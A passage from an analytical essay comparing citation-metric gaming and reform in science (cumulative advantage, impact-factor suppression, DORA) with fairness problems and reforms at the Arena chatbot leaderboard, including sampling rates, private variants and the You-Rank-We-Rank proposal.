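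Merton thought the effect was unfair to young scientists but possibly useful to science, because a famous name gets new work noticed. One study he cites found that about half of the research reports in leading psychology journals were each likely to be read or even skimmed by 1% of psychologists or fewer in the first couple of months. Scientists can't read everything, and a familiar name helps them choose, much as a download count helped Music Lab's visitors decide what to play.

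Price (1976), in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes*, showed how unequal such a process can become even if all papers are equally good. Imagine that each paper has a bag containing one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball. If it is red, the paper gets a citation, and the ball goes back with another red one. If it is black, the paper gets no more citations. The chance of a first citation is 1/2, the chance of a second after the first is 2/3, then 3/4, and so on. The chance of getting at least n citations is therefore

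1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1)

Without the extra red balls, the chance of another citation would stay at 1/2. For 1,000 identical papers, the two rules lead to very different results:

| Citations | Papers if the chance stays at 1/2 | Papers if each citation raises the chance |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 500 | 500 |
| At least 3 | 125 | 250 |
| At least 9 | 2 | 100 |
| At least 99 | 0 | 10 |

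Real papers do differ in quality, but the top ten here were just lucky early on. Someone who saw only the last column might easily assume they were exceptional.

Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012), in *Matthew*, studied how much fame adds to the citations of real papers. They followed scientists appointed as investigators by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large private research organisation. The appointment brings prestige and money, and the money could improve a scientist's later work, so the team looked only at papers already in print. They paired each paper with one by a scientist who had won a different early-career prize. Both papers came from the same journal and year and had been cited at nearly the same rate before the appointment.

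The study's published version, from 2014, compares 3,636 such pairs. MIT News reports that the appointment raised citations by 12%, and by nearly twice as much for papers in less prominent journals. In the 2012 version, the clearest gains were for papers published in the year before the appointment. They received an average of 24 extra citations over the next ten years, while the comparison papers averaged 68 in total. Papers at least three years old when their author was appointed showed no gain as a group.

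The newest papers also had the shortest citation records to match on, so some may have been better than their partners in ways that citations hadn't yet shown. On the other hand, all the scientists in the comparison group had won prizes too, and the gap between a famous scientist and an unknown one could be larger. The results suggest that fame noticeably increases a paper's citations, especially when readers are unsure how good the paper is, but doesn't explain most of them.

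### Totals and win rates

Arena's design blocks both ways that popularity spread in these experiments. Voters can't choose to try a popular model, because the site picks the models, and they don't see vote counts that could sway them. A battle is therefore most like a visit to Music Lab with the counts hidden, the condition Salganik and colleagues used to measure a song's appeal.

Arena's scoring method also helps. Downloads and citations are totals, so a song that nobody plays and a paper that nobody reads both score zero. Nobody records which scientists read a paper and decided not to cite it. Arena records a model's losses as well as its wins. A model that appears twice as often collects about twice as many of each, so its expected score stays the same.

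For a song, the equivalent of a win rate would be downloads per play. *The Benefits of Social Influence in Optimized Cultural Markets* proves, for a mathematical model of Music Lab, that showing download counts increases the expected number of downloads if the site estimates how likely listeners are to download each song and orders the list to get as many downloads as possible. Popularity is more of a problem when it alone decides the order of the list.

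### Models that appear more often

Arena has shown some models far more often than others. Singh and colleagues estimated each model's sampling rate, the percentage of a day's battles that included it, from battles their script entered in early 2025. The highest daily rate for a single model was 34% at both Google and OpenAI, 22.0% at xAI, 17.9% at Meta and 3.3% at Reka, a much smaller company.

These maximums exaggerate the usual differences. Each figure is for a company's most frequently shown model on the day it appeared most, and a company with many models has more chances of a high figure. The script also entered only about 150 battles a day, but 34% of 150 is about 51 appearances and 3.3% is about five, a gap too large to attribute to chance.

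Some inequality in sampling rates makes sense, since a new model needs votes more urgently than an old one. Singh and colleagues object that the rates didn't follow Arena's stated policy or its founders' earlier proposal to concentrate on models whose scores were still uncertain. They first became suspicious in 2024, when Cohere's Aya Expanse seemed to appear much less often than closed models. They also found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired.

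More appearances make a score more precise. Suppose Arena has 1,000 battles a day and two equally good models appear in 34% and 3.3% of them for ten days. The first gets 3,400 votes and the second gets 330. Against opponents of similar strength, their margins of error would be about 12 and 37 points. Both have the same expected score, but the second is much more likely to be ranked well above or below where it belongs.

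More votes make it more likely that the better model ranks higher. If one model is truly 10 points stronger than another, it will rank higher about 74% of the time when each has 1,000 votes and about 98% when each has 10,000. Showing a model rarely therefore hurts a small company with an excellent model, but it can help a company with a mediocre one, because with fewer votes the model has a better chance of ranking too high by luck.

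Singh and colleagues show that companies with more battles tended to have higher top scores. This correlation could arise even if battles don't raise scores, because stronger companies may release more models and Arena shows leading models more often. Exposure could still raise scores indirectly, because a developer can train its next model on the prompts it receives. A high rank could then bring more prompts, which might lead to another high rank. But voters would still have to prefer the next model's answers without knowing who made it.

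### Familiar styles

Hiding a model's name doesn't help if voters recognise its writing. Huang, Nasr and colleagues showed that software could identify most models this way, but nobody seems to have measured how often ordinary voters can. Even a few would matter. If 5% of voters recognise a model and always choose it, its win rate against an equally good opponent rises from 50% to 52.5%, which is worth 17 points, enough to pass several models near the top. (Some voters might recognise a model and vote against it, so fame could also cost points.)

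People might also get used to the chatbot they talk to every day and prefer answers that sound like it, without realising why. A company would then win some blind votes because it is popular.

There is a hint of this in the battles that Arena creates from ordinary chats. The user has already been talking to one model when two randomly chosen models answer the next message. In May 2026, Arena reported that a model had an advantage if it came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier answers. The user may like that company's style, or may find a change of style mid-conversation jarring. Or perhaps a model works better with a conversation started by another model from the same company. That would help this user, but it wouldn't make the model better for someone starting a new chat.

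Whatever the cause, the advantage could help popular companies most. If 40% of these chats begin with one company's models and 2% with another's, the first company's models will have the advantage 20 times as often. This is close to a popularity cascade, even though the voter doesn't see the names of the two new models.

Arena now corrects for the advantage by adding a term for it to the Bradley-Terry formula, much as style control does for length. It announced the correction without saying how large the advantage was. The term removes an average effect, so it will correct too little for a company whose users are unusually attached to its style and too much for one whose users don't care. Arena also says that the new votes narrow the confidence intervals. Without the correction, those votes would have made the scores more precise but biased towards companies that people already use.

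### Does a high rank bring users or money?

A cascade could also develop outside the voting. A company that ranks first might get more press coverage, customers and investment, then use the money to build a better model. Merton described the same process in science, where recognition brings larger facilities for further work. If this happens to chatbot developers, a company could turn a lucky lead into a lead in quality, even if every vote was fair.

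There is little direct evidence that a model's leaderboard rank affects its use, coverage or funding. Hays and colleagues say that the market trusts these rankings, and Singh and colleagues say that Arena has enormous sway over the media and the AI industry, but both teams rely on other publications, including news coverage of Arena. Neither team measured the effects of a change in rank.

Companies clearly believe that rank matters, since Meta put an Arena score in its Llama 4 announcement. But they could be wrong, as they are when they pay for the many advertisements that don't work.

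To test whether rank drives adoption, researchers would need a case where a model's rank changed but the model didn't, since good models should have both higher ranks and more users. The HHMI appointments were a similar case, because they changed scientists' prestige without changing their old papers. Arena created such a case for chatbots in May 2025, when it made style control the default view and some models moved up the displayed ranking while others moved down. If rank drives adoption, the models that moved up should have gained users compared with those that moved down.

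Near ties for first place offer another test, because chance largely decides which model comes out ahead. If the first-place models across dozens of such pairs consistently got more press coverage or sales afterward, the rank itself would probably be the cause. Arena's past leaderboards would supply the ranks for both tests, but nobody seems to have published either one.

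## Which reforms of research metrics worked

Reformers have tried to fix citation metrics by changing the formulas, withholding manipulated figures, publishing data that expose manipulation, and giving citations less influence over careers and funding. To judge any of these reforms, we would want to compare scientists or journals before and after it, ideally alongside others it didn't affect. Researchers have made this comparison for Italy's promotion rules, but those rules increased the influence of citations. Researchers have tested the attempts to repair metrics less carefully.

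### Better formulas

Field normalisation hardly needs a before-and-after study. It gives every field an average score of 1.0, so a university can't raise its average just by hiring biologists instead of mathematicians. (The close agreement between normalised citations and expert panels in physics isn't evidence for this, because that comparison stayed within one field.)

The correction does make cheating easier in fields with few citations. In the earlier example, the average paper had 4 citations in mathematics and 40 in cell biology. One planted citation therefore adds 0.25 to a mathematics paper's normalised score but only 0.025 to a cell biology paper's.

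Something similar happened to Clarivate's annual Highly Cited Researchers list. Clarivate owns the citation database Web of Science and calculates the impact factor. The list starts from papers in the top 1% of citations for their field and year. In 2023 Clarivate stopped including mathematicians. Its head of research analysis, David Pendlebury, says in Retraction Watch's *Math is back as Clarivate boosts integrity markers* (2025) that one topic had taken over the category, which "had all the markings of people gaming". Clarivate's *Highly Cited Researchers* (2026) explains that mathematicians cite little and work on scattered topics, so even a small group of colleagues citing one another can push more influential people off the list. Mathematics returned in 2025, after Clarivate began screening the field's papers in advance.

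Leaving out self-citations would substantially change the impact factors of only a few journals. *From Excessive Journal Self-Cites to Citation Stacking* (Heneberg, 2016) describes an analysis of 5,876 science journals from 2002, whose median self-citation rate was 9%. When the analysts removed self-citations from the impact factors of 153 cell biology journals, 22 journals moved at least five places in the ranking, but the top journals hardly moved.

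Excluding self-citations penalises specialised journals, which may publish much of the relevant work themselves. *The Journal Impact Factor* (2018) describes this as a dilemma, because counting self-citations allows manipulation. *Scientific impact evaluation and the effect of self-citations* (2012) proposes a compromise for the h-index, discounting self-citations when they are frequent instead of removing them all. That might be fairer, but we can't know from a proposal how authors would respond.

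Excluding self-citations also leaves journals free to trade citations with a partner, which raises both impact factors without adding a single self-citation.

Source-weighted indicators give more credit for citations from highly cited papers or journals. The well-known Eigenfactor and SCImago Journal Rank both adapt PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages. In a simple version for papers, each paper's score is 0.15 points plus the points it receives from papers that cite it. Each paper passes on 85% of its score, split equally among the papers it cites. If every paper cites at least one other, the average score is 1.

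Consider the 20 invented articles that fooled Google Scholar, and suppose that each cited the other 19. Each article's score s would satisfy

s = 0.15 + 0.85s

so s = 1. That beats the 0.15 of a paper nobody cites, but it is only average, and a ring of 100 articles would get the same score. A plain count gives each article 19 citations in the small ring and 99 in the large one. The forger could do better by making the other 19 articles cite only one, which would then score about 2.6 (0.15 + 19 × 0.85 × 0.15).

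The drawback is that fame counts twice, because well-known authors already attract extra citations and, under this system, the papers they cite gain more too. Planted citations from a respected journal would also be worth more than before. This is a realistic worry because large journals supplied the citations to small ones in the cases Clarivate reported for 2023 (Mohasel Arjomandi, 2026, *Can open citation data detect citation stacking?*).

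Clarivate asked Domingo Docampo, a mathematician at the University of Vigo, to assess its 2025 nominees in mathematics with an algorithm that weights citations by the quality of their source. The results agreed with Clarivate's own. But Clarivate had already filtered out suspicious papers, so the comparison didn't test whether this weighting resists gaming.

### Withholding impact factors

Clarivate publishes impact factors every June in its Journal Citation Reports (JCR). If a journal's citations look too distorted, the company withholds its impact factor that year, which it calls suppression. If self-citations make up a share s of the citations that count, they multiply the impact factor by

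1 / (1 − s)

Clarivate's *Journals Suppressed from 2024 JCR Data (2025 release)* (2025) lists 16 journals for self-citation, which made up between 49% and 92% of their citations. Counting these self-citations would therefore have made their impact factors about 2 to 12.5 times as high.

Clarivate listed the other four journals, in two pairs, for citation stacking, meaning that one journal in each pair supplied an unusual share of the other's citations. *Genetic Resources and Crop Evolution*, for example, supplied 31% of the citations behind the impact factor of the *Asian Journal of Agriculture and Biology*. Of all its citations to that journal, 83% were to papers from the two years that count toward the impact factor. Clarivate suppressed the supplier as well as the recipient, which at least gives the supplier's editors a reason to refuse.

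Suppressing a journal's impact factor immediately removes a misleading number from public view, but it is much harder to tell whether it deters anyone. The yearly totals come from Retraction Watch's *Seventeen journals lose impact factors* (2024), Retraction Watch (2025) and, for 2026, *南迪塔·夸德里：科研评价改革，需警惕不正当激励*, an interview by 张 (2026) with Nandita Quaderi, Web of Science's editor-in-chief.

| Release | Journals suppressed |
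|---|---|
| 2020 | 33 |
| 2021 | 10 |
| 2022 | 3 |
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 17 |
| 2025 | 20 |
| 2026 | 8 |

Clarivate kept changing what it counted, so the fall from 33 to 3 and the later rise may not mean that deterrence worked and then wore off. Retraction Watch's *Ten journals denied 2020 Impact Factors because of excessive self-citation* (2021) reports that the number of journals in the JCR had just grown from about 12,000 to 20,000. Clarivate attributed the 2024 increase partly to its addition of another 7,200 journals.

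Clarivate may also have changed its thresholds, which it doesn't publish. Mohasel Arjomandi used open citation data to check 85 past suppressions of journals for self-citation. The journal was in the top 5% for self-citation that year in 59 cases, but in the top 1% in only nine. Clarivate therefore left alone many journals with higher shares of self-citations, though some may have had no impact factor to lose. Clarivate also considers how much self-citations change a journal's rank, which depends on how close its competitors are.

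Moderate gaming is unlikely to trigger suppression. In the earlier example, the journal's impact factor rose from 3.0 to 3.5 when each new paper added one citation to the journal's recent work. Those 50 citations are 14% of its 350 total. Even with ordinary self-citation on top, the journal would be far below 49%, the lowest self-citation rate on the 2025 suppression list.

A good test of whether suppressing impact factors deters self-citation would compare journals just above Clarivate's cut-off with journals just below it. If suppression changes behaviour, the journals that lost their impact factors should reduce their self-citation more over the next few years. Only Clarivate could easily run this test, because outsiders don't know the cut-off.

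Clarivate warned five bone research journals in 2018 and suppressed four of them a year later. The warning alone therefore didn't do much, although the journals had only about half a year to react before the next count closed. By 2020 all five had impact factors again, according to Retraction Watch's *Major indexing service sounds alarm on self citations by nearly 50 journals* (2020). Clarivate restores a journal once the odd citation pattern has gone, so these journals had presumably changed. But journals noticed in an extreme year tend to be less extreme later even without a penalty.

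Other journals have lost their impact factors more than once, and Moussa published a study of these repeat cases in 2022. Clarivate objected to the citations that *Climate Change Economics* received from *Environmental Science and Pollution Research*, but its editor, Robert Mendelsohn, openly refused to change. He argued, in remarks reprinted by the Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP, that the journal needs its links with natural science. Mohasel Arjomandi finds that 85.5% of these citations went to papers from the two years that count toward the impact factor. Links between disciplines don't by themselves explain such a preference for recent papers, though a journal that had just begun to interest environmental scientists might show the same pattern.

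Some journals may have switched from self-citation to stacking. Heneberg found three Romanian physics journals with low or moderate self-citation whose impact factors had recently multiplied. The three journals supplied between 56% and 65% of the citations behind each impact factor. These citations were almost absent before the two-year window that counts towards the impact factor and fell sharply after it. Shared subject matter can't easily explain that timing. We would expect this pattern if penalties for self-citation pushed editors towards stacking. But Heneberg didn't compare the journals' behaviour before and after a penalty, so the switch is plausible but unproven.

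Enforcement can also take years. Mohasel Arjomandi's method flagged *Granular Computing* every year from 2016 to 2020, usually with *Information Sciences* as the largest source of excess citations. Clarivate listed *Granular Computing* for 2023, again with *Information Sciences* as the source. If a journal can keep an inflated impact factor for that long, the benefit may outweigh losing the impact factor for a year. However, the method flags between 2% and 5% of journals over nine years, and many of those flags have innocent explanations, such as a society that publishes two related journals.

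Clarivate can also harm innocent journals. In 2020 it suppressed *Zootaxa*, where zoologists publish a large share of newly described species, then restored its impact factor after taxonomists protested. In a comment under Retraction Watch's *Truly devastating* (2023), Clarivate insists that suppression isn't a punishment and implies no motive, but it may feel like a punishment to an editor whose authors go elsewhere.

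Removal from Web of Science is a harsher penalty, and it has produced the clearest change in behaviour. In September 2024, Clarivate stopped indexing new papers from *Heliyon*, a very large journal. *Heliyon* then audited its own papers and issued more than 1,000 corrections, expressions of concern and retractions, of which over 650 were retractions. Clarivate lifted the hold in May 2026 (Retraction Watch, *Clarivate removes hold on mega-journal Heliyon after internal audit, 650+ retractions*). Citation manipulation was only one of the problems, and correcting old papers doesn't guarantee better new ones, but the journal seems very unlikely to have retracted so many without the hold.

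Another large journal, *Cureus*, lost its place on Clarivate's list in October 2025. Cureus says it has since made changes and can reapply in October 2027. Quaderi told 张 that 85% of the journals Clarivate formally re-evaluates are removed. This gives editors good reason to fear a review, but we can't count the journals that behaved better because of that fear.

### Excluded researchers and retracted papers

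Individual scientists can also lose a place on Clarivate's Highly Cited Researchers list, which brings prestige and matters to universities because the Shanghai ranking counts how many listed researchers each one employs. Clarivate excluded about 500 candidates over integrity concerns in 2022, 1,000 in 2023, more than 2,000 in 2024 and 2,400 in 2025. It named 6,868 people in 2025, so it excluded roughly one candidate for every three it named. In November 2026 it named 6,802, but its *2026 Analysis* (2026) gives no total for exclusions.

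The number of exclusions has risen, which could mean more gaming, better detection or both. If exclusion strongly deters gaming, the number should eventually fall, but Clarivate has also changed how it checks. Until 2025 it applied some checks by hand to particular regions or fields, and then it applied them to everyone.

The exclusions changed who gets on the list. About 70% of the researchers listed one year usually reappear the next, but in 2025 only 60% did. Clarivate had also stopped counting highly cited papers by people it had excluded the year before, which made room for others. Nobody has shown that the newcomers do better work, though removing people whose citations came mostly from their own circle probably helps.

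Clarivate probably excluded some researchers from its highly cited list by mistake. It dropped 432 in 2025 for extremely high output, most of whom worked in China, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Hyperprolific authors’ omitted from highly cited researcher list* (2025). In 2026 the company set a separate limit for each field and consequently admitted more clinicians, who tend to publish more papers than geologists, for example. The old limit had apparently excluded some clinicians for publishing at a rate typical of their field. Clarivate doesn't publish the limits because people might aim just below them. That is sensible, but it means researchers can't check whether they were treated fairly.

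Clarivate's newest rule for journals has had little effect so far. Since 2025 the impact factor has left out citations to and from retracted papers. This changed the impact factors of 1% of journals, and no journal lost its impact factor as a result. Only 0.04% of papers in Web of Science have been retracted, though the recent rate is higher, at about 0.2%. Quaderi described the rule as a precaution against future distortion.

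The rule could also discourage retractions. In the earlier example, one paper drew 200 of a journal's 300 citations. Retracting it would now cut the impact factor from 3.0 to about 1.0, so an editor who wants a high impact factor has a new reason not to retract a bad paper. We don't know whether any editor has kept a paper for this reason. The rule also doesn't correct an impact factor that a journal has already advertised, unless Clarivate recalculates it.

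### Public self-citation figures

Since 2019, John Ioannidis of Stanford University and colleagues have published a free database of the world's most-cited scientists, about 100,000 in the first version. It gives each person's citation figures with and without self-citations, so a hiring committee can see whether a candidate's total depends on self-citation, without having to accuse anyone or set a limit.

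A committee can also misread the database's self-citation figures, because the database counts a citation as a self-citation if the two papers share any author. The same broad definition made one Italian researcher look bad because of her co-author's self-citations.

No one has proven that scientists cite themselves less once their self-citation share is public. A good test would compare scientists who barely made it into the database with those who barely missed it, since the two groups have similar careers but only the first has its shares published. A simple before-and-after comparison wouldn't settle the question, because universities and publishers were changing other rules in the same years.

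More practically, public reference lists let outsiders check Clarivate's work. Where the lists were available, Mohasel Arjomandi came within ten percentage points of Clarivate's published self-citation share for 36 of 50 journals. For seven journals whose references were missing, the open data showed no self-citation. References are also missing for several journals that supplied citations in stacking cases, so an outside check could wrongly clear the journals that received those citations.

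Open data can also inflate citation counts. In 2020 the records included thousands of downloads from a biodiversity database, each with its own reference list. If Mohasel Arjomandi had counted them, *Zootaxa* would have had an impact factor above 600, and 99.8% of its citations would have come from sources that weren't journals.

Publicity seems to work best when someone has the power to act on it. In March 2026 Retraction Watch reported that the *International Journal of Surgery* had inflated its impact factor by requiring authors to cite certain reporting guidelines. About a week later, Clarivate stopped indexing new papers from that journal and several related ones. This is only one case, but the timing suggests that the article prompted Clarivate to act.

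### Lowering the stakes

Abramo and colleagues found that Italian professors began citing themselves somewhat more when Italy tied promotion to citation counts. Making citations matter less should reduce self-citation, though the habit may persist after the rules change.

Several reforms try to lower the stakes of metrics by agreement. Editors and publishers drafted the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA) at a meeting in 2012. Signatories agree not to use journal metrics as a substitute for judging individual papers when they hire, promote or fund people. More than 20,000 individuals and organisations have signed. The Leiden Manifesto, which Diana Hicks and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2015, sets out ten advisory principles for using metrics, the first of which is that numbers should support expert judgement.

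Members of the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA) make more specific promises in a 2022 agreement. They commit to relying mainly on qualitative judgement, stopping inappropriate uses of the impact factor and h-index, and publishing plans for doing so. Outsiders can check whether a university has published a plan, but a plan doesn't show that its decisions have changed.

Erin McKiernan and colleagues reported in 2019 on promotion and tenure documents from 129 universities in the United States and Canada. Among the research-intensive universities, 40% mentioned the impact factor or something close to it, and most of the institutions that mentioned it supported its use. They had collected the documents several years after DORA, so the practice had survived, but data from a single period can't show whether it had declined. In the more recent survey by Ibrahim and colleagues,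 most respondents still said they considered citations when judging candidates.

Researchers could test whether signing DORA matters by looking at who gets hired. Before a university signs, candidates with papers in high-impact journals may have an advantage over equally good candidates without them. If signing changes decisions, that advantage should shrink more than it does at similar universities that haven't signed. Until someone shows this, the number of signatures is mainly evidence of how popular the idea is.

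Britain has gone beyond signed pledges by restricting the use of metrics in a funding decision. Panels in the Research Excellence Framework, whose marks determine how universities share public money, may not use journal impact factors, although some can consult citation counts. Impact factors can still influence the results, because panel members can see which journal published a paper, and universities can use impact factors privately when choosing what to submit.

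China made a more drastic change in 2020, when two ministries told universities and research institutes to stop paying cash rewards for papers in indexed journals and to stop relying on counts of such papers when judging people. Wei Quan, Bikun Chen and Fei Shu found in 2017 that some Chinese universities had offered up to $165,000 for a single paper. Ending such payments removes a financial incentive, as long as universities comply.

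We can't tell from the available figures what the policy achieved. Mainland China's share of Highly Cited Researcher awards rose from 7.9% in 2018 to 20.9% in 2026, but the list covers eleven years of papers and China's research was growing quickly anyway. Clarivate judges extreme output over the previous five years, so the many Chinese researchers it excluded on that basis in 2025 had mostly published the papers in question after the policy began. Extreme output therefore persisted among some researchers, though it may have become less common. Promotions and university rankings may also have kept rewarding volume after the cash payments ended.

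### The case for keeping metrics

Giving citations less weight usually means relying more on reviewers, who are expensive. Britain's 2014 research assessment cost about £1,300 for each publication it covered, though that money also paid for other parts of the assessment. Quaderi recalls that Britain began using metrics in its national assessments in the 1990s because it needed a quick, cheap way to choose among too many good projects. She also thinks that a flood of papers written with AI has pushed peer review to its limit. Her employer, Clarivate, sells metrics, but the shortage of reviewers is real.

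Reviewers can also be biased. In an experiment reported in 2022, Jürgen Huber and colleagues sent reviewers the same finance paper, written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known junior researcher. Of the reviewers who saw only the junior author's name, 65% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 23% of those who saw only the laureate's. In 1997 Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold found that women applying for Swedish medical fellowships had to be about 2.5 times as productive as men to get the same competence score. One of their measures of productivity used impact factors, which are flawed but helped them expose this more serious problem in peer review.

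These results are a good argument against replacing every number with a committee, but a weaker one for using citations, since fame raises those too. Anonymous review can remove a name from a manuscript, but a citation count reflects years of decisions by people who knew whose work they were citing. The Swiss National Science Foundation has instead tried drawing lots among equally qualified projects. Quaderi dislikes this, though it costs little and avoids both kinds of favouritism.

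### Ranking the evidence

Better formulas have the strongest evidence of having worked, mainly because anyone can calculate a ranking with and without a correction and compare the results. The comparison shows how much distortion a formula removes today, but not how authors will behave once they know about it.

*Heliyon* and the bone journals changed after Clarivate policed them. We can't say that most reforms were followed by change, but neither of these cases had a comparison group. The Romanian journals may show how other journals adapt to policing.

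Lowering the stakes ranks third, based on indirect evidence. The Italian research is better controlled than any research on suppression, but it measures the effect of a government raising the stakes. Ranking this kind of reform higher would require a similar study of China's cash rewards or of hiring after DORA. Disclosure ranks last because it has helped investigators but there is no clear sign that it restrains authors.

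The ranking could easily be a poor guide to which reform would do the most good. A new formula is easy to test because it changes only a number, but an editor or scientist who wants a better number can look for another way to get it. Lowering the stakes would weaken that motive, but thousands of committees would have to change how they choose people, which is much harder to bring about and to measure.

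## Arena's reforms since 2025 and the remaining proposals

A single company runs Arena and can change its rules quickly, whereas changing how scientists use citations would take the agreement of thousands of committees. Since the dispute over Llama 4, Arena has adjusted its formula, discarded more votes, published more about its methods and added many leaderboards. These changes have probably made the count fairer, but they have done much less about what voters reward or how companies choose which model to release.

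### Formulas and vote filters

Arena's formula has long given less weight to votes on pairs of models that appear often. In July 2025 Arena introduced an improved version of this reweighting and warned that it would widen the confidence intervals. For example, suppose a model has 900 votes against one opponent and 100 against another. If both opponents count equally, the 100 votes carry half the weight, and the result is only as precise as one from 360 evenly divided votes. Bradley-Terry already accounts for the strength of each opponent, so reweighting helps only when a single score can't describe a model's results, as when it does unusually well or badly against an opponent it often meets.

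When Arena began to count battles made from ordinary chats in May 2026, it corrected for the answer's position and for whether a model came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier answers. These battles also involve longer and harder questions and more coding, which the corrections don't adjust for, so a model that is good at code may have gained points without improving. The new mix of questions may make the leaderboard better if it is closer to what people use chatbots for, but it makes scores from before and after May harder to compare.

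Arena also began to filter votes more strictly in July 2025. It keeps only a limited number of votes on the most common 0.5% of prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. A language model also flags votes on prompts that try to reveal who made a model, such as "What is your name?". These make up less than 4% of votes. The first filter should reduce the benefit of training on last month's most popular questions. Neither filter would stop someone who rewords a favourite prompt or uses software to recognise a model's writing.

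In September 2025 Arena started removing votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. It described these votes as "arbitrary, rather than based on the quality of the responses". Arbitrary votes mostly shrink the gaps between models. The filter could miss someone planting votes for one model, who could look normal by voting honestly most of the time. It could also catch honest people with unusual patterns, such as someone who always picks the shorter answer. Arena hasn't published how many votes the filter removes or how many honest people it catches.

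In January 2026, Arena applied its filters more consistently across all votes. It reported that the rankings hardly changed, although scores could move more on leaderboards with few votes. So the overall order doesn't seem to depend much on which suspicious votes Arena discards. This is weaker evidence about planted votes, because a successful campaign might move only one or two models.

### More disclosure and more leaderboards

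Since July 2025 Arena has recorded changes to its methods in a public changelog. It also publishes its ranking code and some of its votes, so outsiders can check the calculation on a sample. But they can't recalculate the current ranking or see which votes Arena discarded. They also still can't see how many private variants each company tests, a number Singh and colleagues had to estimate with a script.

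Arena now labels the score of any model it tested privately before release as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the released model. The label is a fair warning, but it doesn't change the score, so a variant that was lucky in private testing can still rank too high on launch day. Arena could instead discard the private votes and wait for new ones. It did something similar in July 2026, when it recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onwards.

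The growing number of leaderboards comes closest to lowering the stakes. Arena now ranks models separately for search, documents, images, video, code and eight occupational fields, among other things. In August 2026 it divided its agent leaderboard by type of task and added the cost of each task. A lawyer can look for a model that is good at legal questions, and a company with such a model can succeed without winning at everyday chat.

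But each new leaderboard also creates another first place that a company can advertise. If ten companies had equally good models and luck decided each of the eight occupational rankings separately, each company would have a 57% chance of leading at least one (1 − 0.9⁸). Leaderboards with fewer votes also have wider margins of error, and fewer planted votes can change them. Arena has given people more numbers to rely on, unlike DORA, in which scientists and editors promised to rely less on the journal impact factor.

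### The policy and the five recommendations

Singh and colleagues ended their audit with five recommendations. Arena had adopted only one of them in full by April 30, 2026, when it updated its policy a year after the audit.

| Recommendation | Arena's policy in April 2026 | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants, and never let a company withdraw one | Arena publishes the scores of released models but gives those of private variants only to the developer, which can withdraw a variant during testing | For released models only |
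| Set a public limit on each company's private variants | Every company may test several, as far as Arena's system allows | No |
| Retire closed and open models equally | The same criteria apply to all models, with no check that the results are equal | Partly |
| Choose models for battles fairly, favouring those with uncertain scores | Models usually have equal chances, but new and leading ones may appear more often | Partly |
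| Publish which models have been retired | Arena keeps a public list | Yes |

The policy limits private variants as a group. Every battle must include at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles must include only public models. Private variants can therefore fill at most 40% of the places in battles (one of the two places in 80% of them). But the policy sets no separate limit for each company, so a company that tests thirty variants can still choose from far more candidates than one that tests two.

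The rules for retiring models could also produce unequal results. Arena may retire a model when it is no longer accessible, when a newer one in the same series replaces it, or when several companies offer cheaper models with better overall scores. A small open model might be the best choice in Hungarian and still be retired because of its overall score. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had removed more open models than closed ones. Anyone can now use the public list to check whether this is still true.

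Arena has dealt more firmly with the problem exposed by Llama 4. A company can put a model on Arena shortly before its official release, but it must confirm in writing that the two versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the released version. A listed model must also stay available for at least 30 days. These rules should prevent a repeat of the Maverick entry, but a company could still keep a version tuned to please Arena's voters on sale for the required 30 days while most of its customers use another.

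Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* is an undated version of the policy, probably newer because it also covers agents. It still allows several private variants and lets Arena adjust how often each public model appears, but it omits the earlier statement that new and leading models may appear more often. Arena may have changed its practice or just shortened the text.

### You-Rank-We-Rank

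Hays and colleagues propose a method called You-Rank-We-Rank to remove the advantage of entering clones, without Arena having to detect them. Each company would rank its own models from best to worst. Arena would calculate Bradley-Terry scores as usual, then give each model the lowest among its own score and the scores of the models its company ranked above it.

The two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, show how this works. Cohere would have had to say in advance which copy was better. If it had picked the one that scored 1,052, the other's score would have been lowered to match. Otherwise, both scores would have stood. Because the copies were identical, Cohere would have had an even chance of picking the higher scorer, so its best score would have averaged 1,060.5, the same as it could have expected from entering one copy.

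The machine-learning conference ICML has tried a similar idea in peer review, asking authors to rank their own papers. When the reviewers' scores contradict an author's ranking, the method averages those scores. With averaging, ranking Cohere's two copies wrongly would have given both a score of 1,060.5, and the best score would have averaged 1,064.75. The second copy would still have helped, so Hays and colleagues take the minimum instead.

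With enough models and votes, a company can provably gain almost nothing by entering clones under the method. In simulations, the average gain was close to zero, though a clone could still move some models about two places by changing the competition. The method also made the rankings more accurate when companies ranked their own models correctly, because it used information that the votes didn't contain.

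Companies need to know their models fairly well, because the improvement in accuracy disappeared when they ranked roughly as many pairs in the wrong order as there were models. With 300 models, that is less than 1% of the 44,850 possible pairs. Hays and colleagues therefore suggest a version that ignores a company's ranking of two models when their confidence intervals don't overlap. If voters clearly prefer a company's cheap model to its flagship, the cheap model then keeps its higher score.

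A company might also lie about the order. For example, a company with a closed model and a slightly weaker open model might care only about leading the list of open models. Ranking the closed model first would be honest, but an unlucky score for that model could then drag down the open one. Arena could prevent this by applying the correction separately within each leaderboard, but the same two models might then appear in a different order on different lists.

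A more serious gap affects a site that adds models every week. A company could enter one clone, see its score, then add another and rank it above the first, repeating this until a clone scored high by chance. The newest clone would always be at the top of the company's own ranking, so nothing would lower its score. Arena couldn't just forbid companies from ranking new models above old ones, because new models often are better. Hays and colleagues leave this problem for later work.

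You-Rank-We-Rank also makes private testing useful, because a company unsure how to rank its models could find out from private votes, as long as Arena didn't reuse those votes in the public score. Hays and colleagues therefore view private testing more favourably than Singh and colleagues, who want Arena to publish the results. Arena could adopt both proposals. But a company could still release its friendliest variant because voters like friendliness, even if it ranked its models honestly and Arena scored them on fresh votes.

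### Harmonic weighting

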